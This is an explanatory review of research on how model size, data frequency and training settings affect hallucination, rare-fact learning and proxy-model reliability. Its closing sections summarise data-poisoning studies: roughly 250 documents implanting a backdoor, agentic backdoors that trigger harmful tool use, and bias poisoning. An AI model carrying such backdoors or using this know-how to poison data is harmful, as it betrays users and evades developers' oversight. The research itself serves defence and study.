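Parameter count matters most for another source of error, which Kalai and colleagues call poor models. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Since its input is only "out of" in both cases, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. The general lower bound on the error rate is twice the error of the best classifier that the model family can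 represent, which can shrink as models grow.

Limited memory can have a similar effect. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers a model that has seen every true fact and only has to tell those facts from falsehoods. If the model can't store everything, it minimizes loss by giving high confidence to all the facts and some of the falsehoods. Under the paper's theorem, accepting every fact but only 1% of falsehoods takes at least 6.6 bits per fact, and halving that percentage takes one more bit per fact. At 1%, the model would still accept three or four wrong birthdays per person. A small model can therefore hallucinate about facts that recur in its training data, which the singleton rate doesn't count.

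The singleton rate is a lower bound on the hallucination rate, and a small model may hallucinate far more often than that. A researcher who measured a 40% hallucination rate in a small model and attributed it all to singletons would be wrong to predict 40% for a large one. The same lower bound applies to both models if they are calibrated and trained on the same text.

### When the bound becomes empty

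The simple 2024 formula assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in real text and the same chance of being true. Without the frequency assumption, the error term grows with the training set. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the bound then guarantees nothing once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of true ones. If there are a million unseen statements for each true one, that threshold is about a million documents. That might suggest that more data alone could eliminate hallucination.

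Das and Srivastava show that it can't, provided that the model still says new things. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance of failure:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

K is the largest possible number of true statements, and U is the number of unseen statements. With the same million-to-one ratio and a 1% chance of failure, at least 99.99% of the innovation rate is hallucination. This bound does not depend on n or require calibration.

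The innovation rate is less useful for arguing from small models to large ones because it is a property of the trained model and could change with N, whereas the singleton rate could not. Das and Srivastava convert their result back into a bound based on missing mass, but this bound divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is at most 0.00002%.

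### Changing the singleton rate in experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts repeat. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 of these statements and had each model generate 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why a 50% hallucination rate can be compatible with a 100% singleton rate. Models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less, but the relationship between the quantities stayed the same.

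Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformers, all below 1 billion parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant less hallucination. In the smallest model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%, at a singleton rate of 27.65%. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it produced uncertain ones less often. This supports the role of calibration in the theory, but the best timing depended on the architecture. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also tried to fit exact coefficients, but these varied considerably with model class and capacity. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

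In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database, a higher share led to both more false formulas and more correct new ones. Chemistry has patterns, so some unseen formulas are more likely to be true than others, contrary to the regularity assumption.

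They also trained gpt-oss-20b for three or five passes over the data instead of one. Calibration error then rose with the singleton rate, and the link between singletons and correct new formulas disappeared. Changing the number of passes was enough to change the result, even with the same parameter count.

### Base models and deployed assistants

The bounds that require calibration are about base models. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it as an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this often destroys calibration, as does letting a model reason before it answers. An uncalibrated model doesn't have to hallucinate at all. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

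"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination in assistants largely to how developers grade them. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for that response. The paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would improve the expected score only when the model's chance of being right was above 90%.

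Measurements of released models reflect these choices as well as the training data. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy. Some required something mathematically impossible, and others named a plausible software package or feature that didn't exist. The table shows how often models wrote code anyway. The last column covers only invented packages for JavaScript and Rust.

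| Total parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent names | JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This looks like the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. A model can learn general principles about what algorithms can do, but no principle determines whether someone has published a package under a particular name. The result doesn't measure the Kalai-Vempala floor, though, because the researchers chose requests designed to mislead, and the singleton rates of the models' training data are unknown. All the models in the smallest group also date from 2023 or 2024, and all those in the largest from 2025 or 2026, so some of the improvement may come from better training.

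Comparisons within a model family give mixed results. In the comparison that Dasu and colleagues consider their cleanest, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B both had a hallucination rate of 46%. The larger model has nearly six times as many parameters in total, but it uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, against 3.6 billion in the smaller one. Qwen2.5-Coder models use all their parameters for every token, and their hallucination rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion.

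Among open-weight models in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, accuracy rose with size, but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. One reason is that models differ in how readily they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama declined to answer more often, and its hallucination rate was 30%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

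## Rare facts and rare tasks in mixed training data

The singleton rate concerns facts that appear once in the training data. For facts that appear many times, an intuitive but possibly wrong explanation is that a model learns a fact once it has seen it often enough. On this view, if a small model learns a person's birthday after 100 exposures, a large one should need 100 or fewer, and a small model that hasn't learned the birthday only needs more training. This explanation doesn't involve parameter count, so a frequency measured in small models would predict learning at any size.

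The explanation fails because facts compete with the rest of the training data for space in the model. Whether the model learns a fact depends more on the fact's share of the training data than on the number of times it appears, and the share needed depends on the size of the model.

### The same exposures with different results

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters with the Pythia architecture. The mixing ratio is the percentage of training tokens that come from biographies. They measured accuracy by giving the model the start of a sentence about a person and checking whether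 it supplied the right ending.

In one set of runs, Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on 320,000 biographies at three mixing ratios. They adjusted the length of training so that each biography appeared equally often. The last row shows a much longer run.

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Exposures per biography (approx.) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16B | 400 | 87.1% |
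| 40% | 32B | 400 | 39.7% |
| 20% | 64B | 400 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 512B | 3,000 | near zero |

Random guessing would score 0.4%. With 400 exposures, the same model learned most, some or none of the biographies, depending on how much other text it was trained on in between. At a mixing ratio of 20%, even 3,000 exposures didn't help.

The change from learning nothing to learning a lot is abrupt. With training fixed at 32 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model scored 0.8% at a mixing ratio of 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%, averaged over three runs. The training needed to reach a given accuracy grew very fast as the mixing ratio fell toward the threshold. Reaching 40% accuracy at a mixing ratio of 25% took over 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to higher ratios predicted, and more than twice as many as an exponential curve predicted.

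Model size has a threshold too. When Gu and colleagues held the mixing ratio fixed and compared models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then quickly rose above 60%. At higher mixing ratios, smaller models could learn the biographies. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a threshold in mixing ratio, but these runs used at most 20,000 biographies and 2 billion tokens, so they are weak evidence about long training.

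The thresholds are unlikely to come from poor tuning or a misleading metric. They also appear in the loss, which can register partial learning that accuracy misses. The pattern held when the learning rate changed by a factor of 16 and when the batch size changed. Batch size affects how many biographies the model sees per step but not per token, so frequency per token is what matters here.

The thresholds also appear when a model has to learn a task instead of memorizing facts. Gu and colleagues mixed in examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers, a task with far too many possible lists to memorize. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy on new lists after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, but only when the mixing ratio was high enough.

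### Why a model with spare room learns nothing

The 70-million-parameter model should have had plenty of room for the biographies. The five attributes carry about 46 bits of information per person, or about 15 million bits for 320,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in earlier experiments that a model can store roughly 2 bits per parameter, which would be 140 million bits for this one. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) likewise found that total memorization levels off at a fixed amount, so the model memorizes less about each item as the dataset grows.

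Gu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A language model has limited capacity, so it stores the patterns that lower the average loss over the whole training mixture the most per unit of capacity. Web text contains an enormous number of patterns worth storing, and the biographies have to compete with them.

The comparison can be put in terms of the loss law. If the size term for web text is A/N^a, a little extra capacity lowers the loss on web text at a rate of aA/N^(a+1). This rate falls as N grows because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns. Each bit spent on the biographies lowers the loss on them by a constant amount p, the frequency with which any one fact comes up within the biographies. If r is the mixing ratio, the biographies are worth storing only when

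r × p > (1 − r) × aA/N^(a+1)

with A scaled to convert parameters into bits. The left side doesn't depend on model size, but the right side does, so a larger model will store facts that a smaller one passes over. The number of exposures doesn't appear at all. More training on the same mixture doesn't change which side is larger, which is why 3,000 exposures did no better than 400.

Without the web text, nothing competes with the biographies for the model's capacity, and the threshold disappears. A model trained only on equally frequent facts stores as many as it can hold, and the total grows in proportion to its size. A researcher who trained small models on biographies alone would find a smooth and reliable law, with no sign that it breaks down in a mixture.

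For a single fact that makes up a small share of the data, the theory predicts that the minimum frequency needed to learn it is proportional to 1/N^(a+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies of widely varying frequency. They first fitted the loss on web text, which gave a = 0.283 and so a predicted exponent of 1.283. The exponent they measured from the biographies was 1.152. A model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 times rarer according to the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer according to the predicted one. The agreement is good, especially since the prediction came from a different measurement, but the effect of a small error in the exponent grows with the difference in model size. For a model 200 times larger, the two exponents give facts about 450 and 900 times rarer.

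The same relationship appears in released models, though less precisely. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data, and found that larger Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity needed for a correct answer followed a power law with model size within each family, but the slope varied between families. When they fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

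The knapsack account also implies that discarding facts can increase the number a model learns. With fewer biographies and the same mixing ratio, each remaining biography appears more often and may cross the threshold. A model with 410 million parameters scored 0.4% on 1.28 million biographies at a mixing ratio of 20%. Training on a random 56% of them raised the score to 39.8%, while training on 62.5% gave only 1.2%. Discarding half of a set of real Wikipedia biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned. These results are strong evidence for the mechanism because the experiments changed the proposed cause, and few other explanations would have predicted the outcome.

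The theory describes the best possible model with a given capacity, but it doesn't explain how training would arrive at that model. The experiments were also expensive, so Gu and colleagues could repeat few of them with different random seeds.

### Rare tasks and gradient interference

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues argued from the loss law that small models can't learn part of the training distribution. They also studied how training leaves that part out, starting with a simple network that learns several regression tasks at once. Each task has features, which are directions in the input that help predict the answer. A feature's strength is how much of that task's loss it removes. All the tasks share one layer of width N, which can hold N features.

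They define a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by its strength, and they proved that a network of width N with the lowest possible loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task 5%, and that the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The features then rank as follows:

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
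|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network of width four uses all its space for the common task and never keeps anything about the rare one, however long it trains. If it trained only on the rare task, it would learn four of that task's features, so it isn't too small to represent the task. A network of width five keeps the first rare feature, but the second ranks tenth, so keeping both takes a width of ten.

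Near the threshold, a small change in the data can determine whether a network learns anything about the rare task. If the rare task made up 6% of the data, its first feature would have a utility of 0.060, slightly more than the fourth common feature, so a network of width four would learn it instead. In this example, a network of width N learns something about the rare task only if the task's frequency is above 1/(N² + 1). That is 5.9% for width four, 1% for width ten and about 0.1% for width 32.

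In experiments with 32 tasks, the loss on each task closely matched the theory, and training for up to ten times longer didn't lower it. When Huang and colleagues also varied how many features each task needs, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. A network sometimes learned features of a rarer task before the weaker features of a more common one, but utility still predicted the losses correctly.

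Gradient interference causes this. An example of the rare task moves the shared weights toward a rare feature, but the common examples that follow move them back. In the simplest case, with a single neuron and learning rate η, G steps on the common task shrink what the neuron has learned about the rare task by a factor of about e^(−2ηG). With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gap of 100 steps, only about 14% of that learning is left when the next rare example arrives. A wider network can fit the common task well, and the gradients from that task then become weak. What the network learns from one rare example therefore lasts until the next and can accumulate.

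To see whether this happens in language models, Huang and colleagues trained open OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two invented tasks into ordinary pretraining text, using 100 unrelated words to stand for the numbers 0 to 99. The model had to compare two of these hidden numbers or add them, with sums wrapping around to zero at 100. Examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies, and they also solved pairs of words absent from training.

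Spacing also mattered. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches led to a higher loss than inserting one in every batch, even though the total was the same. This is further evidence that the number of exposures alone doesn't explain the loss, and it is what interference would produce. Huang and colleagues also found that gradients from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that would improve the comparison task in the 20-million-parameter model, but were almost perpendicular to it in the 1-billion-parameter model.

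All five models used the same initial learning rate, which weakens this experiment. Small models usually do best with a higher learning rate than large ones, so poor tuning may explain part of the small models' failure. Gu and colleagues varied the learning rate, so their results are less open to this objection. The OLMo models also differed mainly in width, so their results may not apply to models made larger by adding layers. Huang and colleagues didn't test models trained far beyond the compute-optimal point, and they present interference as one of several reasons that larger models learn more.

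### Evidence that small models are good guides to data

Companies routinely train small "proxy" models to decide what data to use for a large one. This practice should fail badly if small and large models learned very different things from the same text, but Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that it mostly works. They trained models of 57 million and 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets, including Wikipedia articles, books, code documentation and selections of web text, and measured every model's loss on six test sets. A dataset that gave the small model a low loss generally gave the large one a low loss too, although the small model used 175 times less computation.

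The small models were informative even on some multiple-choice tests where their accuracy was no better than chance. A model can assign more probability to the right answer without choosing it, so its loss can improve while its accuracy stays the same. On two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, agreement was weaker for the smallest proxies, which used 370 times less computation than the large model. Agreement also varied a good deal across individual questions.

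How closely small and large models agree on the ranking of datasets depends on how researchers train the small model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter model, then compared the ranking with that of a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. With an ordinary learning rate in the small model, the rankings disagreed severely. A slight change in learning rate reversed the order of one dataset and a more heavily deduplicated version of it, because the two did best at different learning rates. When they trained the small model with a tiny learning rate instead, the rank correlation rose above 0.95.

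Training a proxy with a tiny learning rate has been proved to preserve the ranking of datasets, but only for a simplified type of network and as its width grows, so the proof doesn't establish how wide a proxy has to be. A network trained this way also changes little from its starting point, so it probably wouldn't reveal which rare facts a fully trained model will store.

### How both results can be true

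Khaddaj and colleagues measured broad averages, to which rare facts and tasks contribute little. Two models' results can therefore correlate highly across datasets even if the models differ completely on something that makes up a small part of each dataset. In the worked example, the rare task's first feature accounts for only 3% of the loss that a network could remove. Networks of width four and five would agree almost perfectly on which datasets lower the average loss, even though one of them had learned nothing about the rare task.

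Khaddaj and colleagues also made much larger changes to the data. Several of their datasets came from a single source, so a model trained on Wikipedia articles didn't have to divide its capacity between Wikipedia and a much larger body of web text. Gu and colleagues studied what happens when a source is a minority of the mixture, which is closer to how companies use specialized data. They note that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2. Below the threshold, the loss on such a source barely improves, so a small model shows little change even on a measure more sensitive than accuracy.

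If small and large models differ mainly in rare knowledge, they should disagree most on tests of factual recall. TriviaQA, one of Khaddaj and colleagues' two exceptions, is such a test. SQuAD fits less well because its questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

Predicting what a large model will memorize has been similarly difficult. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, describes researchers who tried to use small or partly trained models to forecast which passages a large model would memorize, and concluded that their method wasn't good enough. The paper adds that models seem to absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. Memorization can therefore depend on when a passage appears in training, as well as how often it appears and how large the model is.

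### Frequency relative to capacity

A better explanation is that a model learns a fact when the fact is frequent enough for the model's capacity, given what else is in the data. For facts of similar complexity in the same kind of mixture, the quantity to match between a small and a large model is roughly f × N^(a+1), where f is the fact's share of the training data. Like the Reynolds number, this quantity can match even when the measurements it combines differ.

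Suppose a researcher with a 70-million-parameter model wants to know whether a 7-billion-parameter model would learn a certain fact. Gu and colleagues' measured and predicted exponents imply that the fact should appear 200 to 370 times more often in the small model's data. If such facts make up 1% of the large model's data, the researcher can't achieve this by raising the mixing ratio alone, because it would have to exceed 100%. The researcher would have to use fewer facts and repeat each one more often. That would help show whether the large model learns a typical fact, but not how many facts it learns in total.

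Frequency relative to capacity also explains why the number of exposures can seem to determine whether a model learns a fact or task. If the minimum frequency falls as N^−1.152, the minimum number of exposures in a compute-optimal series falls only as N^−0.152, so a model ten times larger needs 30% fewer. A researcher who tested a few sizes in such a series could easily conclude that a fixed number of exposures is enough at every size. The 70-million-parameter model that failed after 3,000 exposures had trained on about 7,300 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio.

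How far the rule applies depends on a pattern's complexity. A rare pattern can still be worth storing if it takes up very little capacity, which may help explain why models learn simple backdoors from very few documents. The threshold also depends on the competing text, because the knapsack comparison includes how much the model could gain by learning something else.

Larger models provide some evidence that size and frequency work together in this way. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics and scored the references for accuracy. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, a formula based only on model size and the number of published works on the topic explained 60% of the variation in scores. Within single model families it explained 74–94%, though each family included only three to six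 models.

Accuracy in that study rose gradually, without the sharp thresholds that Gu and colleagues found. Gu and colleagues expect this for varied data, since each fact can have its own threshold and averaging over many facts smooths out the jumps. The studies also differ greatly in how much extra frequency would make up for a tenfold smaller model. Smith and colleagues' slopes imply that a topic would need around 600 times more publications, whereas Gu and colleagues' exponents imply that a single fact would need to be only 14 to 19 times more frequent. Much of the gap may come from how frequency is measured, because new publications on a topic mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones. Using a small model's threshold to predict a large model's therefore requires knowing how often the fact itself appears, and the popularity of its subject is a poor substitute.

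## The number of poisoned documents needed to implant a backdoor

Whether a model learns a rare fact depends mostly on the fact's share of the training data, but research on data poisoning seems to contradict this. An attacker can try to implant a backdoor by adding documents to the public web text that companies use for training. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because they appear only under a specific condition. Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are harder to attack because they train on more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 0.1% of the data is 12 million tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 260 million for a 13-billion-parameter one.

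Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes on a compute-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They repeated each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which they measured by how much the perplexity of its output rose when the trigger was present. A rise of more than 50 means the text is noticeably degraded.

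The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250. The last two columns below are approximate readings from graphs published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents seen when the backdoor appears | Final rise in perplexity with 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12B | 0.0035% | 150–250 | 240 |
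| 2B | 40B | 0.001% | 100–200 | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140B | 0.0003% | 100–125 | 400–500 |
| 13B | 260B | 0.00016% | 100–125 | 400–500 |

Davies and Gal (2025), two of the co-authors, wrote in an announcement with the same title that 250 documents can be enough "regardless of model size or training data volume". That is true of the models tested, but the table shows that with 250 documents, the backdoor began to appear in the smallest model only about three-quarters of the way through training and ended up about half as strong as in the larger models.

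### Independence or cancellation

Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant along the compute-optimal path because two effects cancel. Larger models see more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they may also need fewer examples to learn.

The runs with half and double the data change the amount of text without changing the model. If the backdoor required a fixed percentage of poisoned documents, a model trained on double the data would need four times as many as one trained on half. Instead, the backdoor appeared after about the same number in all three cases, both at 600 million parameters and at 2 billion. This rules out a fixed percentage and any strong cancellation, but weak cancellation is still possible. If the required count grew as D^0.1, where D is the amount of data, it would rise by only 15% over a fourfold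 range of data, and if it grew as D^0.2, by 32%. The ranges in the table are too wide to detect either increase.

The 600-million-parameter model with double data and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data trained on nearly the same number of tokens, 24 billion and 20 billion respectively. The larger model seems to have needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents. Along the whole compute-optimal path, the midpoints in the table fall roughly as N^−0.2. Most likely, the amount of clean data has little effect over this range, and a larger model size helps the attacker slightly.

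*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports the second part. In that study, a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. However, the researchers used few random seeds and fine-tuned small add-on modules instead of training whole models.

All the pretraining runs from scratch used between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, far below the 1,900 or so of Llama 3 8B. If the required number of poisoned documents grew only as D^0.1, it would still rise by 58% between 20 and 1,900 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues tested a wider range in fine-tuning, where they mixed poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. The formulas they fitted imply that 100 times more clean data raises the required number by only three to five examples. Many other formulas would fit about as well, but the effect of clean data was clearly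 small.

The researchers also trained three checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, taken about a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through and near the end, on the same amount of poisoned data. All three learned the backdoor equally fast when the learning rate was the same, so the clean text they had already seen gave no protection. This is weaker evidence about clean text that comes between poisoned documents, which is where dilution would happen in a normal training run.

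Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theory of why dilution matters so little. They analyze a single artificial neuron and calculate how strong the signal that sets off the backdoor must be when a fraction π of the data is poisoned. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the network can't adapt its internal features to the data, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. The poisoned fraction in Souly and colleagues' experiments fell by a factor of 22 between the smallest and largest models, so the signal would have to be 4.7 times stronger without this adaptation and 2.2 times stronger with it. The theory therefore explains a weaker dependence on the poisoned percentage, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Seddik and Seddik tested it only on synthetic data and small image datasets.

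### Gradient steps and forgetting

The Pythia experiments used a different behavior, switching from English to German, and varied how poisoned examples were distributed across batches. When more poisoned examples shared a batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behavior. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of successive gradient steps that include some poison. In an ordinary training run, 250 documents scattered among billions of tokens nearly all land in separate batches, so the number of poisoned documents is almost the same as the number of poisoned steps.

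This explanation involves training settings but not parameter count. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. Larger models usually train at lower learning rates, so if the same relationship holds in pretraining, they should need more poisoned documents unless something offsets the effect of the lower rate.

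Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor in the Pythia model. If models of all sizes forget at the same rate per token, this should also make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more clean text between poisoned documents. In the compute-optimal runs with 250 poisoned documents, the average gap was 48 million tokens for the smallest model and a billion for the largest. But Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues' work on gradient interference suggests that larger models may forget more slowly, since wider networks retain what they learn from rare examples for longer. The number of documents needed would then stay constant partly because slower forgetting offsets the wider gaps. Souly and colleagues measured forgetting during pretraining at only one model size, so their results can't show whether this happens.

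The number of documents needed to implant a backdoor also doesn't determine how long it lasts. In the Pythia model, backdoors implanted with three different ways of distributing the poison all worked almost perfectly at first, then faded at different speeds. Fine-tuning meant to imitate safety training reduced their success rate to almost zero. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a base model at the end of pretraining, and a backdoor that works in a deployed assistant could require many more documents.

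### More complex behaviors

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior a backdoor can trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could implant a complex behavior in a frontier model. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more complex behaviors.

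Later evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed can also be constant for a harder behavior, though the number is different. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to implant a backdoor making a 4-billion-parameter model misuse software tools. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

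In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor, implanted during pretraining, that makes an AI agent take a harmful action. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and tested the models after all the later stages of training. The backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Size made a large difference even though the number and percentage of poisoned documents were held constant. However, the results varied a lot between seeds, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and all three sizes used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally well.

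Hu and colleagues also tried using fewer poisoned documents to implant a harder version of the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked on 20% of prompts with the full set of poisoned documents, but on only 1.4% with 2,500. Those 2,500 documents are ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, but the result comes from a single run, and this backdoor was more complex than the gibberish one and had to survive later training.

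A different kind of poisoning shows the opposite trend with size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favor one company over another. Unlike a backdoor, this bias didn't depend on a hidden condition. They held the poisoned percentage constant, so the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet the effect on base models was roughly the same at every size. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. More poison may not have had a larger effect because ordinary web text also discusses these companies and can counteract it.

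All these later pretraining studies used models smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest. No one appears to have published a replication above 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues write that they could not afford a test at the scale of commercial models.

### General damage from corrupted text

Poisoned text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained five models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters with varying amounts of corrupted text, including random characters. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matched model trained without corruption, and found that the relative increase was approximately

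Δ = C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share of the training tokens. If a is 1, ten times less corruption does ten times less damage. If a is 1.3, it does 20 times less.

Both C and a changed with model size and training length, so a law fitted to one small model can't simply be applied to a large one. The effect of size is hard to isolate because the number of tokens per parameter fell from 64 in the smallest model to 21 in the second largest, then rose to 31 in the largest.

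A theory that assumes a smooth loss would give a fixed exponent of 2, because near the weights that minimize the loss on clean text, the loss rises with the square of any small shift in the weights. Halder and colleagues explain the other exponents by pointing out that training stops before the model has finished learning in directions where the loss is nearly flat. As training continues, the part of the clean signal still unlearned shrinks as T^(−β), where T is training time, while the influence of the corrupted text grows as T^γ. Where the two effects balance, the exponent is 2β/(β + γ), which is below 2 and need not be a whole number. Applying this explanation to language models requires several unproven assumptions, but if it is right, training length is part of the mechanism.

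These results don't conflict with a near-constant poison count, because the two studies measure different things. Souly and colleagues measured what a model does when a rare condition is met, while Halder and colleagues measured average performance on clean text and did not measure whether any backdoor worked. A backdoor can work almost every time without affecting that average. With 250 documents, the poisoned share falls by a factor of 22 between the smallest and largest models, so under a power law with a = 1 the general damage would also fall by a factor of 22, even though the backdoor still works. (Halder and colleagues used much larger shares and warn that their law may not hold for very small ones.)

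### Why 250 documents can be enough

A 600-million-parameter model learns a backdoor from 250 documents, yet Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model failed to learn biographies after 3,000 exposures to each. This is partly because a backdoor takes up little capacity, since it links one condition to something the model can already do, and because learning it improves many of the model's predictions in each poisoned document.

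The other part is that the backdoor was not rarer than the individual biographies. Gu and colleagues divided their biographical text among 320,000 people, while all 250 poisoned documents implant the same backdoor. Their 70-million-parameter model learned most biographies when each appeared once per 40 million tokens, some at once per 80 million, and almost none at once per 160 million. Souly and colleagues' smallest model was more than eight times larger, and its training data contained a poisoned document every 48 million tokens. Gu and colleagues' measured exponent implies that a model of that size could learn a fact appearing once per 1 to 2 billion tokens. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the limit would be once per 33 to 66 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents appeared about once per billion.

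If backdoors have a similar threshold, every successful run was well above it. A model that far above the threshold needs only enough exposures to learn the behavior, and moderate changes in the amount of clean text make little difference. The required count could therefore look constant in these experiments but not be enough for a small model trained so long that the poison's share of the data fell below the threshold.

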